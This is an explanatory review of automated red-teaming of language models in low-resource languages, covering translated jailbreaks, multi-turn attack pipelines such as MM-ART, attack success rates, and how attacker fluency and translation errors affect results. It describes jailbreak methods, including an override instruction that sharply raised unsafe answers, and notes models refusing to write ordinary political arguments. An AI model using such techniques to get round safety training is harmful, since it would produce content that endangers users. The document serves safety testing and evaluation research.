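# How well attacker models write adversarial prompts in low-resource languages

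## Automated red-teaming and low-resource languages

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before malicious users do. With a large language model, testers try to elicit answers that the developer trained it not to give, such as help with fraud. Developers use the findings to retrain the model or put filters around it.

People first did red-teaming by hand, and many still do. It is slow and expensive, so researchers have handed more and more of it to language models. This automated red-teaming began around 2022. According to the short history in *TriPlay-RL* (2026), early systems had a model write test prompts. This showed that the idea could work, but the prompts were similar to one another and many were wasted. Later systems rewarded the attacking model for finding something new, or let it adjust to the replies it received.

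### How the automated loop works

The loop uses three models. A tester or another model first sets the goal, which is a kind of unsafe answer that the target model, the one under test, should refuse to give. The attacker model writes a prompt meant to produce that answer, the target replies, and the judge model decides whether the reply is unsafe. The attacker keeps writing new prompts until the judge finds a reply unsafe or the attempts run out.

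Systems differ in what the attacker learns between rounds. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), the attacker revises its last prompt using the history of earlier attempts and a written criticism of the failure. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), the attacker model itself changes slightly between rounds. It writes several prompts for each goal, a scorer grades them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) pushes the attacker towards the prompts that did better than the rest of their group. For some goals, the scorer can be a fixed rule or a small classifier instead of a language model.

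Nearly every step of automated red-teaming requires a model to use the tested language. The attacker has to write prompts in it, the target has to read and answer them in it, and the judge has to read the answers. The attacker also has to read the answers to revise its prompts sensibly. One can take all of this for granted in English, but in isiXhosa any of these steps can go wrong, and the final score may look much the same whichever one did.

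That score is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the target gives an answer judged unsafe. The ASR doesn't show why the other attacks failed. The target may have refused, or it may have misunderstood the prompt and produced something harmless but irrelevant, which isn't evidence that its safety training worked. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore sort answers to *TukaBench*, a set of test prompts in seven African languages, into "jailbroken", "refused" and "deflected", meaning replies that neither comply nor refuse.

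An ASR also depends on what the tester counts as one case. Some testers score every prompt in every language separately. Others let the attacker try several languages and record a success if any of them works, which can raise the ASR but cannot lower it.

Tests can also be single-turn, with one message and one answer, or multi-turn, where the attacker works toward the goal over several messages and can adapt each one to the target's last reply. Multi-turn attacks succeed much more often. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, replayed 55 English conversations written by human testers, and between 52.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 83.6% (GPT-4o-mini) of them ended in harmful answers. Single English questions drew harmful answers no more than 10% of the time from any model they tested. The multi-turn figures are probably too high, because the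 conversations came from a collection of attacks that had already worked on some model, but the gap is very large.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. Researchers often measure this by the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for language models. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%.

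Marx and Dunaiski use the same cut-off and give the share of pages in four languages of southern and eastern Africa: 0.0095% each for Afrikaans and Kiswahili (Swahili), 0.0011% for isiZulu, and 0.0007% for isiXhosa. The isiXhosa share, about one page in 143,000, would have to grow more than a hundredfold to reach the cut-off.

The 0.1% line is a convention. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers on such languages, found little agreement on what the term means. Some papers defined it by the amount of text, and others by the number of speakers, the supply of trained linguists or the lack of basic software.

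The share is only a rough guide to how well a model knows a language, partly because it is an estimate. Common Crawl (2024) runs a language detector called CLD2 over its web pages and counts each page under its main language. CLD2 can recognise 160 languages and misses or mislabels the rest. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on web text in 109 languages, labelled by native speakers. On the 68 of these languages that it covers, CLD2 had an average F1 score of 79.3, where 100 would mean no missed text and no false alarms. None of the other detectors averaged higher on the languages they each covered. For a language that accounts for one page in 143,000, even rare false alarms on pages in other languages could badly distort the count.

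Models also carry over what they learn from one language to another. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments and fitted formulas to predict how well a model would learn a given language. Counting only text in that language gave an R² of 0.70 (1.0 would be a perfect prediction), and adding the text in all the other languages raised it to 0.98. Training on one language helped most with languages that shared its script or family.

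Afrikaans seems to benefit from this. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) reports a model's translation scores for 31 African languages before any special training in them. Afrikaans scored 44.76 on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100, while the average was 8.10. The researchers credit its Germanic roots and Latin script. Kiswahili has the same script and the same share of the web, but it isn't related to a language as large as English or German.

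Script can also be a disadvantage. Akinode and colleagues place Amharic in about the same resource tier as Hausa, but Amharic prompts drew far more off-target replies. They suspect the cause is the Ge'ez script, which current models tokenize much less efficiently than Latin letters.

For an attacker model, though, I would expect the gap between reading and writing to matter more than any of this.

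Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, compared the amount of web text in 14 African languages with GPT-4o's performance in them. The rank correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, though they advise caution because the sample is only 14 languages. In the results they collected for GPT-4.1, accuracy at sorting topics was nearly as high in the African languages (84.8%) as in English (89.7%), but the translation score was much lower (47.3 into the African languages and 73.1 for English). These results suggest that a model can understand a language fairly well and still write it badly, which would limit an attacker model because it has to write prompts in that language.

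### The translated attacks of 2023

Low-resource languages became a prominent topic in AI safety in 2023, when two groups showed that safety training done mostly in English did not carry over to these languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 unsafe English requests from AdvBench, a public test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated its answers back into English and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the requests in English and 79% in the low-resource languages.

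The 79% success rate counts a request as successful if it worked in any of four low-resource languages. Individually, Zulu reached 53%, Scots Gaelic 43%, Hmong 29% and Guarani 16%, which are still much higher than the rate in English. Counted the same way as the 79%, the combined rate was 22% for four mid-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones. About two thirds of the answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because GPT-4 just named the language or translated the request, so the low success rates in those languages are little evidence of how safe the model was.

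Deng and colleagues translated their prompts more carefully. Their dataset, MultiJail, consists of 315 harmful English prompts and their translations into nine other languages. Native speakers translated the prompts, and other native speakers checked a sample. With plain translated requests, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 14.9% of the time in low-resource languages and 4.3% in high-resource ones. For GPT-4, the figures were 10.2% and 3.6%. In English, both models gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time.

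The rate of unsafe answers varied considerably between languages within these averages. On ChatGPT, it was 28.3% for Bengali but 7.9% for Swahili, the same as for Vietnamese, which counts as high-resource. The categories are also loose, since Yong and colleagues class Bengali as mid-resource. In a further test, Deng and colleagues added an English instruction designed to override the safeguards. The average rate of unsafe answers across the nine languages rose to 80.9% for ChatGPT and 40.7% for GPT-4, and resource level made much less difference.

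The earlier work reported a rate for Kiswahili of 83.49% with the added instruction and 7.94% without it. Marx and Dunaiski, who found in 2026 that single translated questions mostly fail, compare their result with the 83.49% rate, which makes the improvement for Kiswahili look much larger than it is.

The 2023 results no longer hold for the stronger commercial models. Akinode and colleagues tested 100 plainly translated requests in each of seven African languages. Depending on the language, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to between 0% and 8% of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 to between 0% and 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller commercial model, did much worse in Yoruba, giving unsafe answers to 58% of requests, compared with 2% in English.

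None of these translated questions required an attacker model. People had written the requests in English, and a human or machine translated each one once. The wording could be stiff as long as the target model could interpret the request. Persuading a target over several turns is much more demanding. The attacker model must interpret each reply, write a fitting response, and keep the conversation believable, all in a language it may write poorly.

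*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to attack other models on goals stated in ordinary language. The paper's listed limitations include that the model was not explicitly trained or tested for attacks in languages other than English, and that the study did not examine how the underlying model's language strengths affect such attacks. It is still an open question how far an attacker model's command of a low-resource language limits what an automated test in that language can find.

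## What goes wrong when the attacker writes directly in a language it knows poorly

The simplest way to test a target in Javanese is direct generation, in which the attacker writes its prompts in Javanese. This needs no translation system, and a fluent attacker can use idioms and local references that a translated English prompt would lack. But an attacker with poor Javanese makes several kinds of mistakes, and a tester who can't read the language may not notice any of them.

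A harmless request illustrates these mistakes as well as an attack would. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026), models wrote everyday persuasive messages, such as one asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts. Suppose a model has to write that message in Javanese to a coworker the sender knows well.

### Slipping into another language

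The attacker's prompt may start in Javanese and drift into Indonesian, the national language, which has far more text online and shares many words with Javanese. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, called this language confusion. It can affect a whole reply, a few lines or single words. Even the strongest models they tested could not reliably stay in the right language when instructed in one language to answer in another. Attacker models often work under these conditions, with instructions in English and prompts due in the tested language.

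A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates by their probability. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points where Qwen3-8B had a token from the wrong language among its candidates. The wrong-language token was the most probable one 56.74% of the time, but a token from the right language was in the top three 99.29% of the time. The model usually has a suitable word available but ranks it too low. The paper proposes blocking tokens from unwanted languages. Its test set had no Latin-script languages, though, and blocking would be much harder for Javanese and Indonesian, which share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary.

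A common measure is the line-level pass rate, the share of replies in which every line is in the right language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) used it to test Llama3-8B, which often switched language, mostly to English. The measure can miss single words in the wrong language, and it needs a reliable language detector, which many small languages don't have.

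*Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) had three commercial models write short texts in six Southeast Asian languages and looked up every word in a dictionary. When the models received only a topic, 3% of words were missing from the dictionary in Indonesian, 25% in Javanese, 41% in Acehnese and 84% in Hitu, a small language of eastern Indonesia. The Hitu figure is probably too high because the Hitu dictionary has only 1,347 words, against 71,017 for Indonesian, and any correct word outside it counts as foreign.

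Stronger models seem to rarely slip into another language or script for long. In *Khmer PFGen-Bench*, Loem, Imajo and colleagues (2026) collected 29,321 answers in Khmer, the official language of Cambodia, from nine models. A filter for unrelated scripts, formatting marks and long runs of Latin-script words removed less than 5% of them.

### Sounding like a translation

A message written entirely in Javanese can still read like English. For example, a model may end it with a word-for-word translation of the English promise to "make it up to you", which a Javanese speaker would understand but never write. Text like this is called translationese.

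In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) consider two main causes of translationese. Models may do much of their processing in an internal form close to English, or they may imitate the translated web pages in their training data. The researchers could not tell which was responsible.

The researchers measured translationese by training a classifier for each language on human writing, half of it by native speakers and half translated. The classifiers use features that depend little on the topic, such as sentence length, grammatical patterns and the frequency of small words. In German, for example, frequent use of *auch* ("also") suggests a native writer and *äußerst* ("extremely") a translator. The German classifier sorted human texts with 99.79% accuracy. It labelled 60.2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's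 texts and 37.6% of Llama 3.3 70B's as translated, although both models had written them directly in German. The Spanish figures were 56.6% and 34.7%.

Human readers noticed much less than the classifier did. A native German speaker who judged single sentences did not think any of Gemini's were translations. The sample was small, with 60 sentences per language across all text types, and the classifier had passages of about 2,000 tokens. Still, the result suggests that much of the effect is too faint to put off a human reader. Both models are older ones.

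The models produced less translationese in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish, even though Greek and Pashto have less training text. Valentini and colleagues suggest that models see fewer translated texts in these two languages, and that flexible word order may also help. The Pashto result is less certain than the others because its classifier was only 87.5% accurate, and some of the Wikipedia articles used as native writing may themselves be translations. A low score also doesn't mean that the Pashto was good, since text full of wrong word endings would score low too if it didn't look much like a competent human translation.

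Writing directly in a language does not guarantee natural prose. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic benchmarks, concludes that the text quality of model-written data can be no better than that of machine translation.

### Wrong register and forms of address

Unlike English, Javanese has several ordinary words for "you", and many common verbs and nouns change with the pronoun. *Kowe* suits a close friend but would be rude to a manager. *Panjenengan* shows respect, but sounds stiff or even sarcastic in a message to a lunch companion. The English instruction to write to "my coworker" doesn't specify how close or senior the coworker is, so the model has to guess, and it has probably seen little casual written Javanese to learn from.

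Valid words can also make a message sound odd to a local reader if they come from another regional variety. In one set-up, Sinanta and colleagues gave the models a list of dictionary words to choose from. The Javanese dictionary mainly covered the variety spoken in Yogyakarta, and an annotator who speaks the Arekan dialect found some of the words unfamiliar. The researchers think this is partly why the word list lowered fluency ratings in Javanese.

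Register errors are hard to measure. A general fluency rating can pick them up, but it doesn't separate them from mistakes in grammar and vocabulary. Pauli and colleagues used a judge model to compare the tone of messages across languages, and the judge rated GPT-5 mini's Japanese as significantly more formal and polite than its English. This shows that the model changes its tone with the language, but judging whether it does so by the right amount takes a native speaker who knows who is writing to whom.

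### Lost or altered meaning

Models, much like human writers, use a similar word when they lack the right one. Small grammatical errors can do more damage. In Javanese, *nyilih* means to borrow and *nyilihake* means to lend. Suppose someone asks a coworker for a swap and offers to lend them a motorbike in return. With the wrong ending, the offer becomes a request to borrow the coworker's motorbike. A similar error in a red-teaming prompt could turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and the target's harmless answer would then look as if its safety training had worked.

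Testers often check a translated prompt by back-translation: they translate it back into the original language and compare the two versions. When the attacker writes directly in the low-resource language, there is no original, so testers can only compare an English translation with the instructions the attacker was given. Translation systems also tend to turn clumsy sentences into smooth ones, which may hide the attacker's errors. Having a native speaker check the prompt is safer but takes longer.

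### Repetitive output

An attacker model needs to write varied prompts, because a hundred versions of one prompt test little more than the first. If the model knows only a few ways to make a polite request in Javanese, the requests it writes will soon resemble each other.

Sinanta and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash write 1,000 five-word sentences in Minangkabau, a language of western Sumatra, and measured the share of word sequences that were both new and in Minangkabau. When they gave the model only a topic, the share fell from 32% in the first 100 sentences to about 15% over all 1,000. Some decline is inevitable in any language because common phrases recur. The researchers did not run this test in a high-resource language, so the result doesn't show how much worse the model does in Minangkabau.

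Part of the problem comes from post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, and it affects well-resourced languages too. Loem and colleagues compared equal numbers of answers from the open model Gemma-4-31B before and after this stage, splitting the answers into overlapping runs of three written units. The share of distinct runs fell from 54% to 20% in Khmer and from 31% to 14% in Japanese. The two versions of the model received differently formatted prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

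Using several attackers may help. With 40 Khmer answers per question, those from a single model family contained 59% of the short character sequences in a separate set of answers, compared with 74% for answers from a mixture of eight families.

### The cost of poorly covered scripts

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, learns common letter sequences from its training text, so a frequent English word is usually a single token. A tokenizer trained on little Khmer may break a Khmer word into many fragments. Khmer and Amharic characters also take three bytes each in the standard encoding, compared with one for an unaccented Latin letter. The lunch message could then need several times as many tokens as in English.

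Text in a low-resource language often takes more tokens. Commercial providers charge by the token, so the same test costs more, and a multi-turn conversation reaches the model's length limit sooner. The model also has to make more correct choices in a row to spell each word. Researchers usually measure the difference by counting tokens per word or by comparing token counts for the same text in two languages. The second method works better for Khmer, which doesn't put spaces between words. Figures for the effect on attackers are hard to find, but Javanese should be less affected because it is normally written in Latin letters.

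### How well current models write

Sinanta and colleagues also had two native speakers of each language rate the texts for fluency from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for texts that Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from a topic alone.

| Language | 5-word sentences | 15-word sentences | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.99 | 4.95 | 4.76 |
| Vietnamese | 4.67 | 4.74 | 4.72 |
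| Javanese | 3.96 | 4.24 | 4.39 |
| Minangkabau | 3.50 | 3.56 | 3.42 |
| Acehnese | 3.07 | 2.85 | 2.63 |
| Hitu | 1.79 | 1.66 | 1.61 |

Models differ greatly in ways the averages don't show. For 15-word sentences in Acehnese, Gemini scored 4.65, GPT 2.77 and Claude 1.13. In Minangkabau, Gemini scored 4.87 and Claude 2.08. A tester using Claude Haiku as the attacker might conclude that models can't write Acehnese, while one using Gemini would see little problem. Length also matters. Gemini scored lower on Acehnese paragraphs, at 4.02, and a persuasive message is closer to a paragraph than to a sentence.

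These are cheaper models, and their makers' best models may do better. The five Indonesian languages share vocabulary, and all six languages use the Latin alphabet, so the scores may be higher than they would be in other low-resource languages.

Khmer is a harder case because it has its own script and no large close relative. Loem and colleagues had two open models answer school-level questions in Khmer. They ran the answers through an automatic filter, and a native speaker checked a sample of those that passed for correctness, completeness and spelling. The researchers estimate that 30% of the answers by the post-trained Gemma-4-31B were valid, and 2% of those by Qwen3-30B-A3B. In Japanese, the estimates were 68% and 38%. The Japanese questions were different, and an answer could fail because the model lacked the relevant knowledge, so the gap isn't purely due to language.

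The largest commercial models do much better in Khmer. On the benchmark's overall scale (higher is better), Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.875 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.853, compared with 0.712 for Gemma-4-31B. Four small models built for Southeast Asian languages scored between 0.28 and 0.35. The score depends heavily on how closely an answer resembles other models' answers, so an unnatural phrase that they all share would raise it. The benchmark can identify models that write Khmer poorly, but it can't reliably pick the best one. One native speaker's rankings agreed with it in 97.4% of comparisons between a leading model and a small one, but in only 59.8% of comparisons among the leading models, where guessing would give 50%.

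Testers can't leave the rating to another model either. Sinanta and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's fluency scores with human ones. The model's scores were nearly unbiased for Indonesian, but 0.58 points too high for Acehnese and 1.19 points too high for Hitu. An automated system that checked its own prompts this way would let through much of the worst writing.

### Persuasion outside English

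A fluent message can still fail to persuade. Pauli and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 mini changes the style of its persuasive texts with the recipient's gender. The model wrote texts in 16 languages, and GPT-4o compared them on 19 features of style, such as emotional appeals and directness. The style changed with gender in largely the same way across languages, but the researchers did not measure whether the texts would persuade anyone.

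*IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested persuasive attack prompts on five models in English and several Indian languages. The least effective approach was the same in every language and still succeeded 52% to 62% of the time. The most effective approach in English succeeded 73.76% of the time, but a different one did particularly well in Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, so an attacker that uses the same approach in every language may miss weaknesses.

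Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource, so the success rates are some evidence on persuasion in such languages, but they depend on the targets' safety training as well as on the writing. No study found so far measures how well models persuade people in a low-resource language.

### BabelSafe

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt at direct generation so far. To produce attack prompts, it instructed the generator to reason and write wholly in the tested language and to follow local conventions of tone and politeness. It covers Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, Canadian French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. None of these is low-resource, so the benchmark shows what direct generation can do under good conditions.

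GPT-5 extracted safety rules from 17 laws and policy documents in their original languages. A language model, which the paper does not name, then wrote prompts that break each rule and similar prompts that don't. Later steps added more local context to the prompts and turned some into attacks on safety filters. Qwen3-8B wrote the unsafe answers. The finished benchmark has about 51,000 items.

Five models labelled each item as safe or unsafe, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. First- or primary-language speakers then labelled 80 items per language setting, with ten people judging each item. Their labels matched the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time, ranging from 88.1% for the simplest prompts to 72.6% for the answers. These checks covered whether an item breaks a rule, but the researchers do not report rating the prompts for fluency or register, even though the instructions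 asked for both.

Zhao and colleagues tested the prompts on safety filters, which classify text as safe or unsafe, so the results are detection rates, not attack success rates. None of the 11 existing filters flagged more than 44% of the attack prompts as unsafe. The researchers' own filter, BabelGuard-7B, flagged 92%, but they had trained it on prompts built from the same rules and templates, and they gave it the relevant rule with each test prompt. The other filters' low scores may be due as much to unfamiliar rules as to convincing writing. The paper doesn't compare these prompts with ones that a model wrote in English and then translated, so it is unclear whether reasoning in the tested language improved them.

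### Inability and refusal

An attacker may also fail because its own safety training stops it from writing attacks. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models play scammer and potential victim in 18,648 dialogues in English and Chinese. They left out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused at the first turn however the researchers worded the request.

Many dialogues broke down even among the eight remaining models, mostly because a model's safety limits took effect. Subtracting the other reported outcomes gives a breakdown rate of about 28% in Chinese and 21% in English. Refusal rates may therefore vary by language, though the model playing the victim could also have caused some of the breakdowns.

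Yuan and colleagues didn't test any low-resource languages, and it's hard to predict whether an attacker model would refuse less often when writing in one. In 2023, safety training in English carried over poorly to such languages, so an attacker with instructions in Zulu might refuse less often. If its instructions are in English and only its output is in Zulu, the English safety training may apply in full.

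Open refusals are easy to spot, but a model may also partly refuse by writing a prompt too mild to test anything. A tester who can't read the language could easily mistake this for weak language skills. The lunch message can serve as a control. If the attacker writes a good lunch message in Javanese but a weak attack, it is probably partly refusing. If both are poor but its attacks in English are strong, the likelier cause is poor Javanese.

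The control has to be innocuous enough that models don't refuse to write it. In Pauli and colleagues' study, all 13 models wrote the everyday messages, but GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 often refused to write arguments on political questions such as lowering the voting age.

Testers can avoid many refusals by training an open model to attack, but the model may be less fluent. Sinanta and colleagues dropped Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B from their main experiment because both wrote much less fluently than the commercial models, particularly in the low-resource languages.

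## Writing the attack in English and translating it

An attacker model that writes poor Javanese may still write excellent English, so a tester can have it write in English and use a translation system to produce the Javanese. This translation pipeline avoids many of the problems of direct generation and lets the tester read the whole conversation in English. But it works well only if translation preserves each message's meaning and its effect on the model that receives it.

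### How MM-ART works

Researchers at Amazon built a pipeline of this kind, called MM-ART, to test models in long conversations and several languages at once. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, describe the process:

1. A small open model reads five opening messages that people wrote about one type of harm, and writes new ones in English.
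2. Amazon Translate, a commercial service, translates an opening message into the tested language, and the target answers in that language.
3. Amazon Translate turns the answer into English.
4. The attacker, an open model called Mixtral-8x7B, reads the English version of the conversation and writes the next message in English.
5. The system repeats the cycle until the conversation has five turns.

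The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also works only in English. The attack counts as a success if any of the five answers is unsafe.

The researchers kept the attacker in English because language models generally work best in English, and because they observed qualitatively that the generated text got worse when they prompted models in other languages. They ruled out human translators, who would take far too long at this scale. The experiments used 1,485 opening messages, and each one started a new conversation for every target and language.

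MM-ART keeps two copies of each conversation. The target receives the copy in the tested language, and the attacker receives the English copy, which contains the attacker's messages as originally written. If the translator garbles a message, only an odd reply can indicate the error to the attacker.

Translation doesn't help when the attacker model refuses to write the attack. Singhania and colleagues used Mistral's models to write the opening messages because stricter models, such as Llama and Claude, refused. A language model used as the translator could refuse too, but this seems to be rare. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to translate 300 harmful requests into Chinese, and it refused one.

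### What MM-ART found

The table gives MM-ART's average ASR across six target models.

| Language | After one turn | After five turns |
|---|---|---|
| English | 23.6% | 40.9% |
| Spanish | 22.8% | 44.7% |
| French | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| German | 27.7% | 53.0% |
| Arabic | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Hindi | 38.3% | 65.8% |
| Japanese | 42.2% | 71.1% |

A conversation that has produced an unsafe answer stays a success, so the ASR can't fall from one turn to the next. The conversations that were still safe after the first turn are more informative. Going by the table, about 23% of these became unsafe over the next four turns in English, and 50% in Japanese. Translation clearly didn't stop the later messages from working in Japanese, a language that translation systems handle well.

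The paper's headline average of 68.5% for languages with non-Latin alphabets covers only Hindi and Japanese. Including Arabic lowers it to 65.3%. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) repeats the higher figure as about 68%. The original paper's other headline figure, up to 195% more vulnerabilities outside English, compares five turns in Japanese with one turn in English.

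The ASR also depends heavily on the judge. With Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe text, the average was only 11.2%. The ranking of the language groups stayed the same, and a manual review suggested that Llama Guard missed many unsafe answers.

The main limitation for studying low-resource languages is MM-ART's choice of languages. Spanish, French, German and Japanese all have a great deal of text online, and Deng and colleagues class Arabic as medium-resource. Hindi probably has the least text of the seven, but *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) still groups it with the higher-resource languages. The paper lists 24 billion tokens of Hindi in a large collection of web text, compared with 1 billion of Swahili and 0.09 billion of Igbo, a major language of Nigeria. MM-ART's five-turn results therefore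 provide very little evidence about languages like Igbo.

### Human and machine translation

Singhania and colleagues checked whether machine translation weakened their attacks by comparing MultiJail's human translations with machine translations of the same questions. They measured the ASR after the first turn. In Italian, Arabic and Thai, the type of translation made no significant difference, though the machine version usually did slightly better. In Bengali, the only one of the four languages they label low-resource, the human version did better by less than five points.

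They conclude that translation is viable. This seems right for opening questions in well-resourced languages. The Bengali gap is harder to dismiss, because the first-turn attack success rate on these questions was only 15% to 40% in the seven main languages, so a few points could be a sizeable part of the total.

Deng and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023, which Singhania and colleagues cite as a reason to trust machine translation. Averaged over nine languages, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 10.19% of the human-translated questions and 11.15% of the machine-translated ones, but most of the questions were short and direct.

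In the same study, Deng and colleagues also machine-translated the longer English instruction they had used to override the safeguards. ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages. They suspect that ChatGPT no longer fully understood the instruction. The translation may also have been poor, and they did not report a human translation of the instruction for comparison. Whatever the cause, translating the longer text reduced the attack's success far more than machine-translating a short question did.

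Translation can also change the tone of a prompt. *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) compared two sets of test prompts, one made from MultiJail's human translations and the other from a language model's translations. The prompts based on human translations had a higher ASR on five of six targets and nearly the same ASR on the sixth, Claude 3 Sonnet. On Mistral 7B, for example, the ASR was 43.2% with human translations and 35.3% with the model's. Yet the targets mostly understood the prompts based on the model's translations better. GPT-4o gave a relevant answer to 87% of them, compared with 67% of the prompts based on human translations.

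Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's formal, direct wording made harmful requests easy to recognise, while the human translators had used slang and less direct language. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a clear, accurate translation can still weaken an attack.

Even switching from one machine translator to another can change the results. Nawal and colleagues gave models harmful requests with a link to a relevant web page, and measured how often the models that opened the page then gave a harmful answer. They translated the requests into Hindi and Igbo with each of two small GPT models. In Hindi, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers 63.0% of the time with one translator and 49.1% with the other, and the average for four commercial models fell from 65.2% to 59.9%. In Igbo, the average barely changed (75.8% and 76.1%), so it's hard to predict where the choice of translator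 will matter.

### Persuasion over several turns

MM-ART compares human and machine translation only in the first turn. Singhania and colleagues explain that a machine translates all the later turns in either case, which could hide any difference between the two versions of the opening message. The comparison is a sensible way to test the opening message, but it doesn't show how translation affects the rest of the conversation.

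A persuasive reply is harder to translate than an opening question because it also has to match the tone of the earlier messages. Suppose an attacker model uses this pipeline to persuade a Javanese coworker to swap lunch shifts. The translator has to render the English "you" as either the familiar *kowe* or the polite *panjenengan*. MM-ART translates each new message separately, so the sender might sound friendly in one message and distant in the next. Translating the coworker's replies into English also loses information. If the coworker takes offence and switches from *kowe* to *panjenengan*, the English will probably say "you" both times, and the attacker will miss a change that a Javanese speaker would notice at once and apologise for.

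MM-ART rarely got an unsafe answer from a target that had refused at first, even in English. On average, the targets refused the opening message in 29% of conversations, and 6.6% of these conversations later produced an unsafe answer. In English, that rate was 3.8%. Most of MM-ART's successes therefore came from conversations where the target hadn't refused at the start. Singhania and colleagues say that the refusal stays in the conversation and makes later attempts harder. They also say they still need to evaluate how relevant the attacker's later messages are, which would be a first step towards judging how persuasive those messages are.

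A better test would keep the English-speaking attacker and have bilingual people translate every message and answer in some of the conversations. Any difference in ASR would then be due to the translation. Marx and Dunaiski compared human and machine translation over whole conversations in African languages, and the human translations did better, but their attacks started from fixed English conversations.

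Other recent studies of less-resourced languages use only single prompts. Anyanwu and colleagues tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and *IndicSafe* (2026) is a safety benchmark for South Asian languages. Both leave multi-turn testing to future work.

### How translation errors add up

A five-turn conversation needs ten translations, five of the attacker's messages and five of the target's answers. If each translation keeps the necessary meaning with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, all ten do so with probability *p*¹⁰. This is about 90% for *p* = 0.99 but only about 60% for *p* = 0.95, although a translator that gets 19 of 20 messages right would look quite good in a single-turn test.

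This is only an illustration, but it can use real figures. Nawal and colleagues had language models check whether 296 translated requests kept the meaning of the English ones. The table shows the share that passed and what that share would imply for ten translations in a row. A range means that different checking models gave different results.

| Language | Single requests that passed | Chance that ten in a row would pass |
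|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 99.0–99.7% | 90–97% |
| Haitian Creole | 96.6% | 71% |
| Swahili | 91.2–96.3% | 40–69% |
| Lao | 88.5% | 29% |
| Igbo | 74.0–93.9% | 5–53% |

The wide range for Igbo is partly due to different standards. The lowest figure comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed any translation that only partly kept the meaning or the harmful intent. It judged that 93.6% of the Igbo requests kept their harmful intent, so many of the failed translations were still usable as tests. Human reviewers can be more lenient. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), they checked 100 Google Translate prompts per language and accepted about 97%. At that rate, the chance of ten acceptable translations in a row would be 74%.

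The calculation leaves out several things, most of which make it too pessimistic. Errors tend to cluster, since a translator that gets a technical term wrong once will probably get it wrong again. If *p* averages 0.95 but all the errors fall in half of the conversations, about 67% of conversations have no errors, instead of 60%. A single error also doesn't always ruin a conversation, because the target can often guess what the attacker meant and the attacker can rephrase. Some attacks succeed on the second turn, before most of the translations happen.

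However, the calculation only measures whether a translation keeps the original meaning. A message that keeps its meaning but sounds rude would pass, even though it could end any chance of persuading the reader. The table also covers only translations out of English, and translations into English may have a different error rate.

Errors in translating the answers back into English can change the score even if the conversation itself went well. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o label answers in the original language, then label them again after an open translation model had translated them into English. For 163 answers to Igbo requests, the two labels agreed 72.4% of the time, and the share labelled harmful rose from 46.6% to 57.1% after translation. For Swahili, the labels agreed 83.1% of the time, and the share rose from 51.4% to 58.8%. In another of their experiments, the Swahili share barely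 changed.

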